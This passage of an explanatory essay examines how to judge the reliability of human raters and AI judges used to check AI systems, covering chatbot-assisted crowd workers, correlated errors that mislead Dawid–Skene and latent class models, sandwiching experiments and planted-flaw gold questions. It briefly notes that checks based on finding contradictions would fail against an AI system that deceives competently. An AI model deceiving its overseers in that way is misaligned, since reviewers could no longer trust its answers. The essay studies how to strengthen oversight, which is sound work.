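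| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |

Reverse shibboleths did badly here but were among the best tests in Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' study, so their value must depend heavily on the particular questions.

If ten out of 1,000 respondents are agents, reCAPTCHA will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 69 people, so almost nine out of ten flagged respondents will be human. A client who refuses to pay everyone with a low reCAPTCHA score will therefore mostly be denying pay to honest workers.

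Unusual behaviour can also come from humans. One group of researchers suggested that bots had entered a study on Prolific because some response times looked odd. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov compared the data with results from a similar offline task and found the concerns unfounded. The original researchers accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but also showed that AI agents could do such experiments.

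Behavioural traces can reveal an agent, or a person who pastes in a paragraph. They reveal much less about a rater who photographs two answers with a phone, asks a chatbot which is better and clicks on the one it picks, because a human still moves the mouse and clicks, and pastes nothing. To detect this kind of cheating, a client may have to examine the rater's choices.

One option is to adjust peer prediction scores using an AI model's answers to the same items, which removes the reward for copying. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested this score as a cheating detector on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. They replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed, or mostly gave the most common answer.

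On average, the score ranked a cheater below a real rater 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the Dawid–Skene model and 50% for chance. But some real raters still scored below the average cheater, and the method works best when the client uses the same language model as the cheaters. Cheaters could also evade it by mixing a chatbot's answers with their own judgement in more elaborate ways.

Identity checks deal with a different problem, people who lie about where they live or who open several accounts. Checking identity documents and location can keep them out. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, investigated MTurk workers whose poor answers made them look like bots. When shown pictures of things with different names in American and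 Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% of the suspect workers gave the Indian name. The suspects who appeared for video interviews were real people, often with little English.

Identity checks don't show whether someone uses a chatbot, and an account can change hands after the check. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes checks on phone numbers, public records and location, but 8.6% of Verasight's respondents still failed at least one of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests. Stricter checks also put off some of the people that online research is good at reaching. Tchernichovski and Jacoby say undocumented workers and political minorities are likely to refuse biometric identification.

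Keeping records on each worker across many tasks is the most promising way to detect chatbot use, because a few people account for so much of it. Suppose a detector catches half of all assisted submissions and wrongly flags 0.6% of the others, the false alarm rate Gordon reports for Prolific's check on free text. If 1% of submissions are assisted, slightly more than half of the flags in a single study will be mistakes, on average. But over 1,000 submissions, an honest worker will collect about six flags, while someone who uses a chatbot as often as the 21 heaviest users did will collect about 33. This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but a few honest people might trigger them repeatedly, for example because they write their answers in another program. The platform should therefore investigate a bad record before banning anyone.

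Only the platform can keep such records, since each client usually sees just a small part of a person's work, but a client can do something similar on a smaller scale. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting only people who gave good data to the main one. If the client judges the data by correct answers alone, this could select people who use the best chatbots, so the client should also check how people produced their answers in the first study.

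### Why a correct answer may not be enough

A client who only wants correct labels for photographs might not care whether a worker used AI to get them. AI use matters much more when raters are supposed to check an AI system independently, because raters who get their answers from that system are deferring to it.

Suppose a developer uses raters' answers to measure the accuracy of the AI system in the earlier worked example, which is right 75% of the time. Careful raters agree with it on 67.5% of items and deferring raters on all of them. If one rater in ten defers, average agreement rises to almost 71%, and the developer may think the system has improved when it hasn't changed. If only 1% of answers come from the system, agreement rises by about a third of a percentage point, which most projects could ignore.

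Something similar happens even when nobody cheats. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Scoring the model against those labels, instead of labels from unaided people, raised its F1 score a lot, by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

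Gold questions that an AI system gets wrong would still expose raters who copy its answers. As AI systems improve, clients will find it harder to write questions that the systems get wrong but a careful person gets right.

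## Are raters' errors independent enough for agreement to reveal the truth?

A client without gold questions that catch copying can still compare raters with one another, but this works only if the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and its failure conditional dependence. In the worked example, the careful raters' errors are conditionally independent, but the deferring raters' errors are not, because those raters all copy the AI system.

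### What copied answers do to the model

Suppose three deferring and two careful raters judge every item. The majority vote is then always the AI system's answer. The Dawid–Skene model usually starts from that vote, so the deferring raters look perfect. The careful raters appear to be right only on the 67.5% of items where they agree with the AI system. In the next round the three deferring raters decide every item, so the estimates don't change and the algorithm stops.

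| Rater | Real accuracy | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three deferring raters | 75% | 100% |
| Two careful raters | 85% | 67.5% |

A client who removes everyone below 70% will dismiss the two best raters and keep the three who did no work. The labels are also less accurate than they could be. Both careful raters reject the AI system's answer on about 20% of items and are right on 91% of those, but the model never outputs their label.

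Better starting values wouldn't help, because the wrong estimates fit the data better than the raters' real accuracies do. Three independent raters with 75% accuracy would all agree on only 44% of items, but these three agree on every item. On average, the answers to an item are about 2.4 times as probable under the wrong estimates as under the real accuracies. Over 100 items, that ratio compounds to more than 10³⁸.

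The three-rater formula is wrong in the same way. With two deferring raters and a careful one, the deferring raters agree with each other 100% of the time and with the careful rater 67.5% of the time. The formula then gives each deferring rater an accuracy of 100% and the careful rater 67.5%. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) works out how such estimates depend on the agreement between three medical tests, and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

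The deferring raters don't need to be a majority. With two of them and three careful raters, majority vote is right on 90% of items. If the client then runs Dawid–Skene to improve on the vote, the algorithm gradually gives more weight to the two raters who never disagree with each other. It ends up returning the AI system's answers, which are 75% accurate.

A rater who always answers A does much less harm than one who copies another rater. Two raters who always answer A agree on every item, but their errors are still independent in the required sense, because each would answer A whatever the truth and seeing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's. If one of them joins three careful raters, the model estimates that this person answers A just as often when the truth is B, and gives the vote no weight. The model can therefore discount useless raters, but it counts the real information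 in copied answers several times.

### The trace that dependence leaves

The client can sometimes tell that something is wrong. If the two careful raters were independent and right 67.5% of the time, as the model estimates, they would agree on

0.675² + 0.325² ≈ 0.56

of the items. They actually agree on 74.5%. With 100 items, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

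Unfortunately, the gap doesn't show which group to distrust. Here are two explanations of the same answers:

| | The three raters who always agree | The other two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy an AI system that is right 75% of the time | Each right 85% of the time, with independent errors |
| Expertise | Are experts and always right | Each right 67.5% of the time, with shared misconceptions |

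In the second explanation, the two weaker raters are both wrong on 19.75% of items, perhaps because they learned from the same bad textbook. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 10.6%. Both explanations predict the same frequency for each combination of answers, so no amount of further data from these raters could separate them. A client who knows how the raters work may still have a good idea which is true.

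*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, using logic to find every set of judge accuracies that is consistent with the answers, including those in which errors are correlated. This can still help a client who requires 85% accuracy from every rater. Two raters who both meet that standard can disagree on at most 30% of items, because one of them must be wrong each time they disagree. A careful and a deferring rater disagree on 32.5% of items, so at least one of them falls short, though the client can't tell which.

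### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often have to evaluate several tests for a disease without a perfect test to compare them with. They use essentially the same model as crowdsourcing clients, with tests in place of raters and patients in place of items.

Adding terms for dependence may not fix the model. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimated accuracies, and that with few tests, the usual statistical comparisons may not reveal which kind is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that telling two common forms of dependence apart is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer. Most labeling projects fall in that range, because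 each rater counts as a test and most clients buy three to five answers per item.

Researchers who later learn the true answers can measure how much dependent errors distort a model's estimates. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes three hearing tests given to 666 people. According to a reference test, the three tests wrongly flagged 36–54% of people without a hearing impairment. The model, fitted only to the three tests' results, estimated these rates at 13–31%. The tests missed 25–38% of people with an impairment, but the model estimated 10–24%.

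Spencer's other example is closer to human rating. In a survey, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about bad grades, and researchers checked the answers against university records. On two of the questions, about a quarter of those who had received a D or an F didn't report it. The model estimated only 1–2%. Presumably most people who hid a bad grade once hid it again, so their answers agreed.

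Spencer explains why the estimates tend to be too favourable. The model is fitted without the true labels, so in effect it constructs the hidden categories that make the classifiers look as accurate as possible. His proof doesn't cover raters like the two careful ones, who know something about the truth that the hidden categories leave out, and the model can greatly underestimate their accuracy.

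Standard checks for dependence can also point to the wrong tests. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, of which only the first two had dependent errors. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size and other settings, fitted a model that assumed independence, and looked for pairs of tests whose correlation the model failed to explain. This check flagged the dependent pair 12.1% of the time and the third and fourth tests, which were independent, 64.9% of the time.

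The explanation is the same as in the rating example. In one typical case, all four tests were 90% accurate. The dependent pair agreed on 87% of patients and the model predicted 86%, so the check showed no problem with that pair. But the model fitted that pair well only because its accuracy estimates were wrong, and those estimates led it to predict 79% agreement for the third and fourth tests, which actually agreed on 82%. The check worked as intended in a few settings, such as when the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. In that case, the model's estimates depended mainly on the accurate tests and were already close to the truth.

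The simulations also give little reason to rely on large samples. The check detected that the model was wrong somewhere in 58.5% of datasets with 500 patients and 86.9% of those with 5,000. However, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) found in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that tests of fit often miss important dependence at the sample sizes real studies use. A client who doesn't notice the problem is also worse off with more data. In the simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, the 95% intervals for the dependent tests' sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test detects) contained the true value only about 18% of the time overall, and 5% with 5,000 patients.

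### Hard items

Raters' errors can be dependent without any copying, because hard items lead many people to make mistakes.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, tested whether this matters on two standard datasets. In one, five dentists judged about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether one sentence implied another. They fitted each model, used it to generate artificial datasets, and checked whether these resembled the real one. The Dawid–Skene model, which Carpenter and Passonneau had earlier recommended, failed this test. It predicted too little agreement on both datasets. On the dental data, fewer than one in 1,000 artificial datasets matched or exceeded the real one on a measure of how the votes were spread across X-rays.

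Their replacement model keeps each rater's separate error rates for "yes" and "no" items and adds a difficulty for each item. Adding difficulty was enough for the model to pass the test on the dental data. Further versions include guessing and the other item features in Wullschleger and colleagues' extended models. Han and colleagues call the case where most raters reliably give wrong answers an open problem.

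Adding difficulty helps with the ordinary errors of people who work separately, but it could make copying harder to detect. In the example with three deferring raters, a model with difficulty can account for the two careful raters' frequent agreement by treating the items on which both reject the AI system's answer as very hard ones that both got wrong. With enough variation in difficulty, it can reproduce their 74.5% agreement exactly. The gap that the client noticed then disappears, and the model still scores the deferring raters at 100%.

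### Correlated AI judges

Many developers now use AI systems as judges, alone or alongside people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

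Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement would probably occur even among unrelated models. But errors were more alike among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Improving the judges may therefore make their remaining errors more dependent.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for scoring others. This judge model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

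Using a different type of AI system doesn't necessarily make errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing out any reasoning. All of them judged the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, as measured against human labels, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

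On all seven sets of texts with graded ratings, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For replies from AI assistants, their average agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy human labels, or AI judges that are all stricter than the people were, could produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the people are right. But a client who added one person to a panel of these judges and used agreement to judge reliability would probably conclude that the person was the unreliable one.

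More judges help less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the noise only as much as averaging this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two.

Researchers still develop methods that assume independence. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates the quality of each text and the reliability of each AI judge together, without human labels. The method uses the order of the ratings (a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1), so it needs far less data than Dawid–Skene, which learns a separate probability for every combination of true and assigned rating. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models. When AGORA had 50 news summaries to learn from, its scores had an average correlation of 0.545 with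 human ratings, compared with 0.518 for a plain average and 0.514 for Dawid–Skene. Its lead over the plain average was smaller for dialogue (0.728 to 0.715) and translation (0.450 to 0.441).

Ahn recognises that judges from the same model family may share errors, and reports that AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of cases when a panel contained two related models. This supports using AGORA instead of the plain average, but is less reassuring about independence, because shared errors also harm the plain average. If Kim and colleagues are right, the errors of unrelated models aren't independent either. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias that all its judges share, and recommends using it alongside human evaluation where the stakes are high.

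### Making errors more independent

The easiest way to stop raters from copying the AI system's answer is to hide it. Suppose the three deferring raters then judge for themselves and are right only 65% of the time. Each is less accurate than before, but their errors are now independent. With enough items to estimate every rater's accuracy, Dawid–Skene gets about 91% of the labels right, up from 75%.

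Hiding the AI system's answer doesn't stop raters from asking another chatbot, and clients can't hide the answer when raters have to judge it, as in debate, where the judge has to read the AI systems' arguments. People also make similar mistakes without help from AI, as the dentists did. Clients who can hide the answer could ask raters for a judgement before and after showing it. The first judgement is useful evidence, and the change between the two shows how much the rater defers to the answer.

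Clients can also look for raters with different sources of information. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) discusses four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, another parasitic disease. Two detect antibodies, so both tend to miss patients who produce few of them. The other two are both more likely to be positive when there are many parasites in the body. An antibody test and a parasite test should therefore share fewer errors than two antibody tests. Similarly, one reviewer of an AI system's code might read it while another runs it on new inputs. Having both read the code adds less, and buying AI judges from two companies may add less than it seems to.

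### Modelling the dependence

If the client knows who copied whom, the statistical problem is easy. In the example with three deferring and two careful raters, the model counted the three copied answers as separate sources, but the client can count them as one. That leaves three independent sources, with accuracies of 85%, 85% and 75%. The three-rater formula recovers these figures, and a majority vote of the three sources is right on 91% of items.

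Discovering the dependence from the answers is much harder. In 2026 simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, models with extra terms for pairs of tests that err together did far better than models that assumed independence when the researchers specified which pairs were dependent. The researchers also tried including a term for every possible pair and letting the model shrink the unnecessary ones towards zero.

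With 2,000 patients and a single dependent pair, this approach always found the pair, but it also flagged each independent pair 13–17% of the time. In the most complex case, where four of the five tests were dependent on one another among both sick and healthy patients, it found only 13–15% of the real dependencies and often failed to reach stable estimates. The estimated accuracies were still less biased than those that assumed independence, so the extra terms can help even when they don't show which tests are dependent.

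Results with AI judges are less encouraging so far. Ahn's comparison included CARE, a method designed to allow for hidden factors that influence several judges at once. CARE did no better than the plain average with 50 news summaries, and worse than AGORA on all three tasks. Shared errors could still matter, because a method has to learn about them from limited data, and the extra uncertainty can cancel the benefit of accounting for them.

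### Checking a random subset

Checking some of the items can settle whether the copying or the expertise explanation is true, which neither hiding answers nor modelling dependence can do. In *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), Albert and Dodd combined test results from many patients with definitive diagnoses for some of them, which made it easier to choose between models of dependence. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, definitive diagnoses for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the kind of dependence the model assumed.

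A few checks can rule out the expertise explanation, which requires the three agreeing raters to be right every time. If they are really copying an AI system with 75% accuracy, the chance of finding no mistake in 16 randomly chosen items is only 1%. The client needs more checks to rank the raters, because the ten-point gap between a careful and a deferring rater reaches two standard errors only after about 130 random checks.

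The client can save effort by checking items on which both careful raters reject the majority's answer. The AI system is wrong on 91% of these, so two checks have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of its errors. But these items aren't representative, so a client who scored raters on them alone would put the AI system's accuracy at 9% instead of 75%. Albert and Dodd's analysis also covers studies in which a patient's chance of being checked depends on the test results, and it accounts for that selection.

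Combining the checked items with the rest can also make raters look more accurate than they are. Suppose a client checks 100 random items, adds them to 10,000 unchecked ones and runs the ordinary Dawid–Skene model with the known answers fixed. The deferring raters get about 25 of the checked items wrong but agree perfectly on everything else, so the model treats the 25 mistakes as rare slips and estimates their accuracy at 99.8%. Albert and Dodd avoid this by using models that allow for dependence between raters' errors. A simpler solution is to score the raters only on the 100 checked items, which would put the deferring raters at about 75% and the careful ones at about 85%.

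Random checking is the most reliable of these remedies because it doesn't require the client to guess how the raters' errors are related. However, the sample can only include items that someone can check. If raters copy each other only on items that are too hard to verify, the checked items will make them look more independent than they are.

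## Does reliability on checkable questions carry over to questions with no answer key?

Gold questions and random checks need answers that somebody already knows. Oversight methods like debate matter most for questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether a long AI-written safety argument is sound. A client who tests raters on known answers and then trusts their verdict on such an argument is assuming that raters who do well on the first kind of question will also do well on the second.

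### Researching an AI system's answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge AI answers beyond their own expertise. They gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 two-option questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Experts had written or checked the questions, so the correct answers were known. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the text into a search engine.

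Each question had three steps:

1. The participant said how likely each option was to be right.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave a new probability. They knew that the AI system was right most of the time but not always. In fact, it was right on 75% of the questions.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

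About half the participants also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look up. They ended up right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups would have done about as well by copying the AI system every time.

The suggestions probably failed because they weren't very good. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

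Doing their own research made people more confident in the AI system's answers, even when those answers were wrong. According to the extended version of *Confirmation Bias*, this also happened among the last 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI system and had counted this in its favour. That is weak evidence when someone who isn't a surgeon is researching a question about surgery, because they may not recognise a contradiction.

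People moved towards the AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong, but their odds on it grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right. That difference may not stop them from accepting wrong answers. For example, someone who starts at even odds might move to 6 to 1 in favour of a right answer and 3 to 1 in favour of a wrong one. They would then be 86% sure of the right answer and 75% sure of the wrong one, so they would accept both.

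The overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how many errors people caught. Someone who accepts 90% of the AI system's right answers can score 74% while rejecting only 26% of its wrong ones.

Another ten people answered the same questions using only web searches. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4–6 points in the two main groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI system's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. This is what one would expect if seeing the answers pulled people's scores towards the AI system's own 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. But the group was small and not randomly assigned.

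Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and two-option questions, and they think the bias may be weaker with better methods, such as a debate over several rounds, or with expert judges. An earlier experiment of theirs gives some support for showing both sides. 192 people on Prolific each discussed four questions with an older AI system that was also right 75% of the time. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69% of the time. The gap came from the questions the AI system got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

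The same people took four reasoning tests with known answers, which allowed a rare direct test of whether such scores predict how well people judge AI answers. Scores on two of the tests, a logic puzzle and a set of trick questions, had no significant correlation with accuracy on the main task. The correlation was 0.25 for numeracy and 0.15 for formal logic. The true relationships may be stronger, because a score based on four questions is largely luck. Still, there is little evidence here that screening raters with general reasoning tests helps.

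### Which gold questions catch deference

The people who worked alone and the people who saw the AI system's answers had the same average accuracy, so a client who looked only at accuracy couldn't tell independent judgement from copying. Whether gold questions can tell them apart depends on how the client chooses them. The table shows the expected scores of the careful and deferring raters from the worked example, along with a contrarian who always rejects the AI system's answer:

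| Gold questions | Careful | Deferring | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 85% | 75% | 25% |
| Only those the AI system gets right | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Only those the AI system gets wrong | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Half of each | 85% | 50% | 50% |

A rater who defers to the AI system scores slightly worse than a careful rater on random gold questions, but perfectly on gold questions that the AI system gets right. A client could easily end up with only questions of the second kind by accident, for instance by writing the key with an AI system's help or by dropping items on which the experts and the AI system disagree. A set split evenly between questions the AI system gets right and questions it gets wrong exposes both the deferring rater and the contrarian.

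The client needs examples of the AI system's mistakes to build that mix, but can only use mistakes that somebody has already caught, which excludes any that fool everyone.

### Questions that experts can answer and raters can't

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study oversight before AI systems surpass everyone. Researchers pick a task on which an AI system is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, which is why the approach is called sandwiching. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the AI system without help from experts, who judge the results at the end. If the results are poor, the researchers improve the oversight method and try again. They hope to find a method that works at the first attempt on many tasks and with increasingly capable AI systems, so that people can rely on it when no expert is able to check the answers.

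Anthropic's 2022 experiment, the first test of the idea, used two sets of multiple-choice questions, whose answer keys replaced experts. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, not enough time to read the story. Participants could ask an AI assistant anything they liked.

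| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI system alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI system | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the AI system did better than either people or the AI system alone, which was encouraging. But the experiment was easier than real oversight in one important way, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. This feedback seems to have made little difference to their scores, which rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the experiment.

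The researchers also removed the best participant from each group of five, because the two had scored 84% and 89% without help, which left little room for the AI system to improve their scores. Anthropic acknowledges that removing them makes it harder to see cases where AI assistance doesn't help.

Participants were also overconfident. Their combined vote reached the maximum possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. In real oversight, where there is no answer key, nobody would have noticed the roughly 16 wrong answers.

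Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. They suspect that participants answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI system. Participants sent the AI system an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger AI system. If cross-examining the AI system had exposed its mistakes, one might expect longer conversations to help.

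A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. With four options per question, a score of 57% is what people would get if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. Suppose they instead give the AI system's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those questions, its accuracy when asked directly. Their score is then

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

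which is what they actually scored. The AI system was probably somewhat less accurate on questions that people didn't know, so the close match is partly luck. The transcripts don't prove that people deferred, either, since hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

The story questions are better evidence that people can check an AI system's work. Nobody knew the answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link on these questions between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants reported asking the AI system for a quotation that supported its answer and then looking it up, which they could do because they had the story in front of them. A judge of an AI-written safety argument can sometimes make a similar check, for example by rerunning an experiment, but often has no such text to consult.

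Raters who defer to an AI system only when they don't know the answer are a serious problem for gold questions. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 80% of the gold questions but only 10% of the real ones, which are harder, and copies the AI system on the rest. Suppose also that the AI system is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question.

| | Gold questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's accuracy | 95% | 77.5% |
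| AI system's mistakes that the rater catches | 80% | 10% |

This rater scores 95% on randomly drawn gold questions, compared with 85% for the careful rater. On the gold questions that the AI system gets wrong, this rater scores 80% and the careful rater 85%. In the real work, this rater catches only a tenth of the AI system's mistakes. A sandwiching experiment with questions as hard as the real ones would reveal the problem, but only for questions that some expert can answer.

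Sandwiching experiments need tasks on which experts outperform the AI system, and there are fewer of these as AI systems improve. Researchers can still run the experiments with weaker systems, but then they have to assume that the results carry over to stronger ones. In the Prolific experiment, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the AI system had originally got the question wrong. In 40 of these, they succeeded by drawing contradictions out of the system, piecing together what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a system that is wrong but consistent, or one that deceives competently.

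### Planted and annotated flaws

If nobody knows where an AI system's real mistakes are, the client can deliberately add others. This turns almost any piece of work into a gold question, even if nobody could write a complete answer key for it.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, on a large scale. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they were supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code without knowing where the bugs were.

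These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but caught far fewer of the bugs than the AI critics of the time did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing short reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. An attention check would not have detected any of these problems.

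The method's weakness is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with real ChatGPT bugs that contractors had caught in ordinary work, and found that the planted ones were more severe on average and harder to find. But because the real bugs had already been caught, they were probably easier to find than those everyone had missed.

Suppose a client plants 100 flaws in a body of AI-written work, and reviewers find 44 of them along with 22 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there were 22 / 0.44 = 50 real flaws, and 28 remain. If real flaws are only half as easy to find, there were 100, and 78 remain. The client can't tell from the reviewers' results which estimate is right. Training the AI makes the second case more likely, since it tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers catch.

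It is realistic to expect raters to catch 44% of planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that judges videos of teaching. Researchers planted errors in its verdicts, and education experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct verdicts. They caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the planted false negatives.

Omissions may be especially hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and all seven they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. A reader can notice a wrong number on the page, but has to know what a paper should contain to notice an omission. A client who plants only wrong statements will therefore probably overestimate how much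 reviewers catch. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

Experts can mark the flaws that AI systems make on their own, rather than planting flaws. *FindTheFlaws* includes both planted and naturally occurring flaws, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. It also tests recognising that a solution is flawed separately from naming the flaw, which an ordinary gold question does not separate. GPT-4o recognised flawed answers to difficult science questions about as well as some other AI systems did, but was worse than they were at naming the flaws.

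The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons. The best AI system identified the problem in 40% of them, compared with a human score of 26%. These items are difficult partly because skilled programmers often disagree about what the flaw is. But a rater who accepts such an argument because its conclusion is right would pass a normal gold question.

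Asking raters to name the flaw makes a gold question much more informative, because a rater who guesses at random is right half the time about whether a solution is flawed but can hardly ever describe the flaw. Neither can a rater who rejects everything. Someone has to grade the descriptions, which takes more work than checking letters against a key. *FindTheFlaws* used an AI system for this grading and notes that the system may have favoured certain styles of explanation.

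Annotated flaws also depend on experts who can find them, and AI systems are already better at finding them for some tasks. On medical questions chosen to be difficult for AI systems, a single clinician identified the error in 34% of flawed solutions, while the best AI system identified it in 80%. Several clinicians worked together on the answer key, so a panel would have scored higher than one person. On Lojban, the human expert matched the best AI system.

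AI critics can show that human approval is unreliable even when no flaws have been planted. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer alongside the criticism, and these people substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without the critic, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had picked out suspicious answers and may have persuaded some people of problems that weren't there. But they suggest that two raters can agree on an answer because both missed the same flaw.

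### Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions

Risk analysts have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. They ask experts about quantities that nobody has measured, such as how likely a dam is to fail, and want to know which experts to trust. Roger Cooke's "classical model" mixes these target questions with seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions at the time, but the analysts know them or will learn them later. Cooke and Goossens review 45 expert panels, nearly all of which used seed questions.

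Experts give a range instead of a single answer. In *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, for example, they gave a median, a lower value that they thought the truth had a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper value that they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding. The truth should therefore fall between the lower and upper values 90% of the time.

The method gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. In a simplified version that counts only how many true values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, an expert with three misses out of ten would score 7%, one with five misses 0.16%, and one with seven misses about 0.0009%. The full version also checks how often the true value falls on each side of the expert's median estimate.

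The second score, information, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The expert's weight is then proportional to

statistical accuracy × information

if their statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. The analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. They then use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

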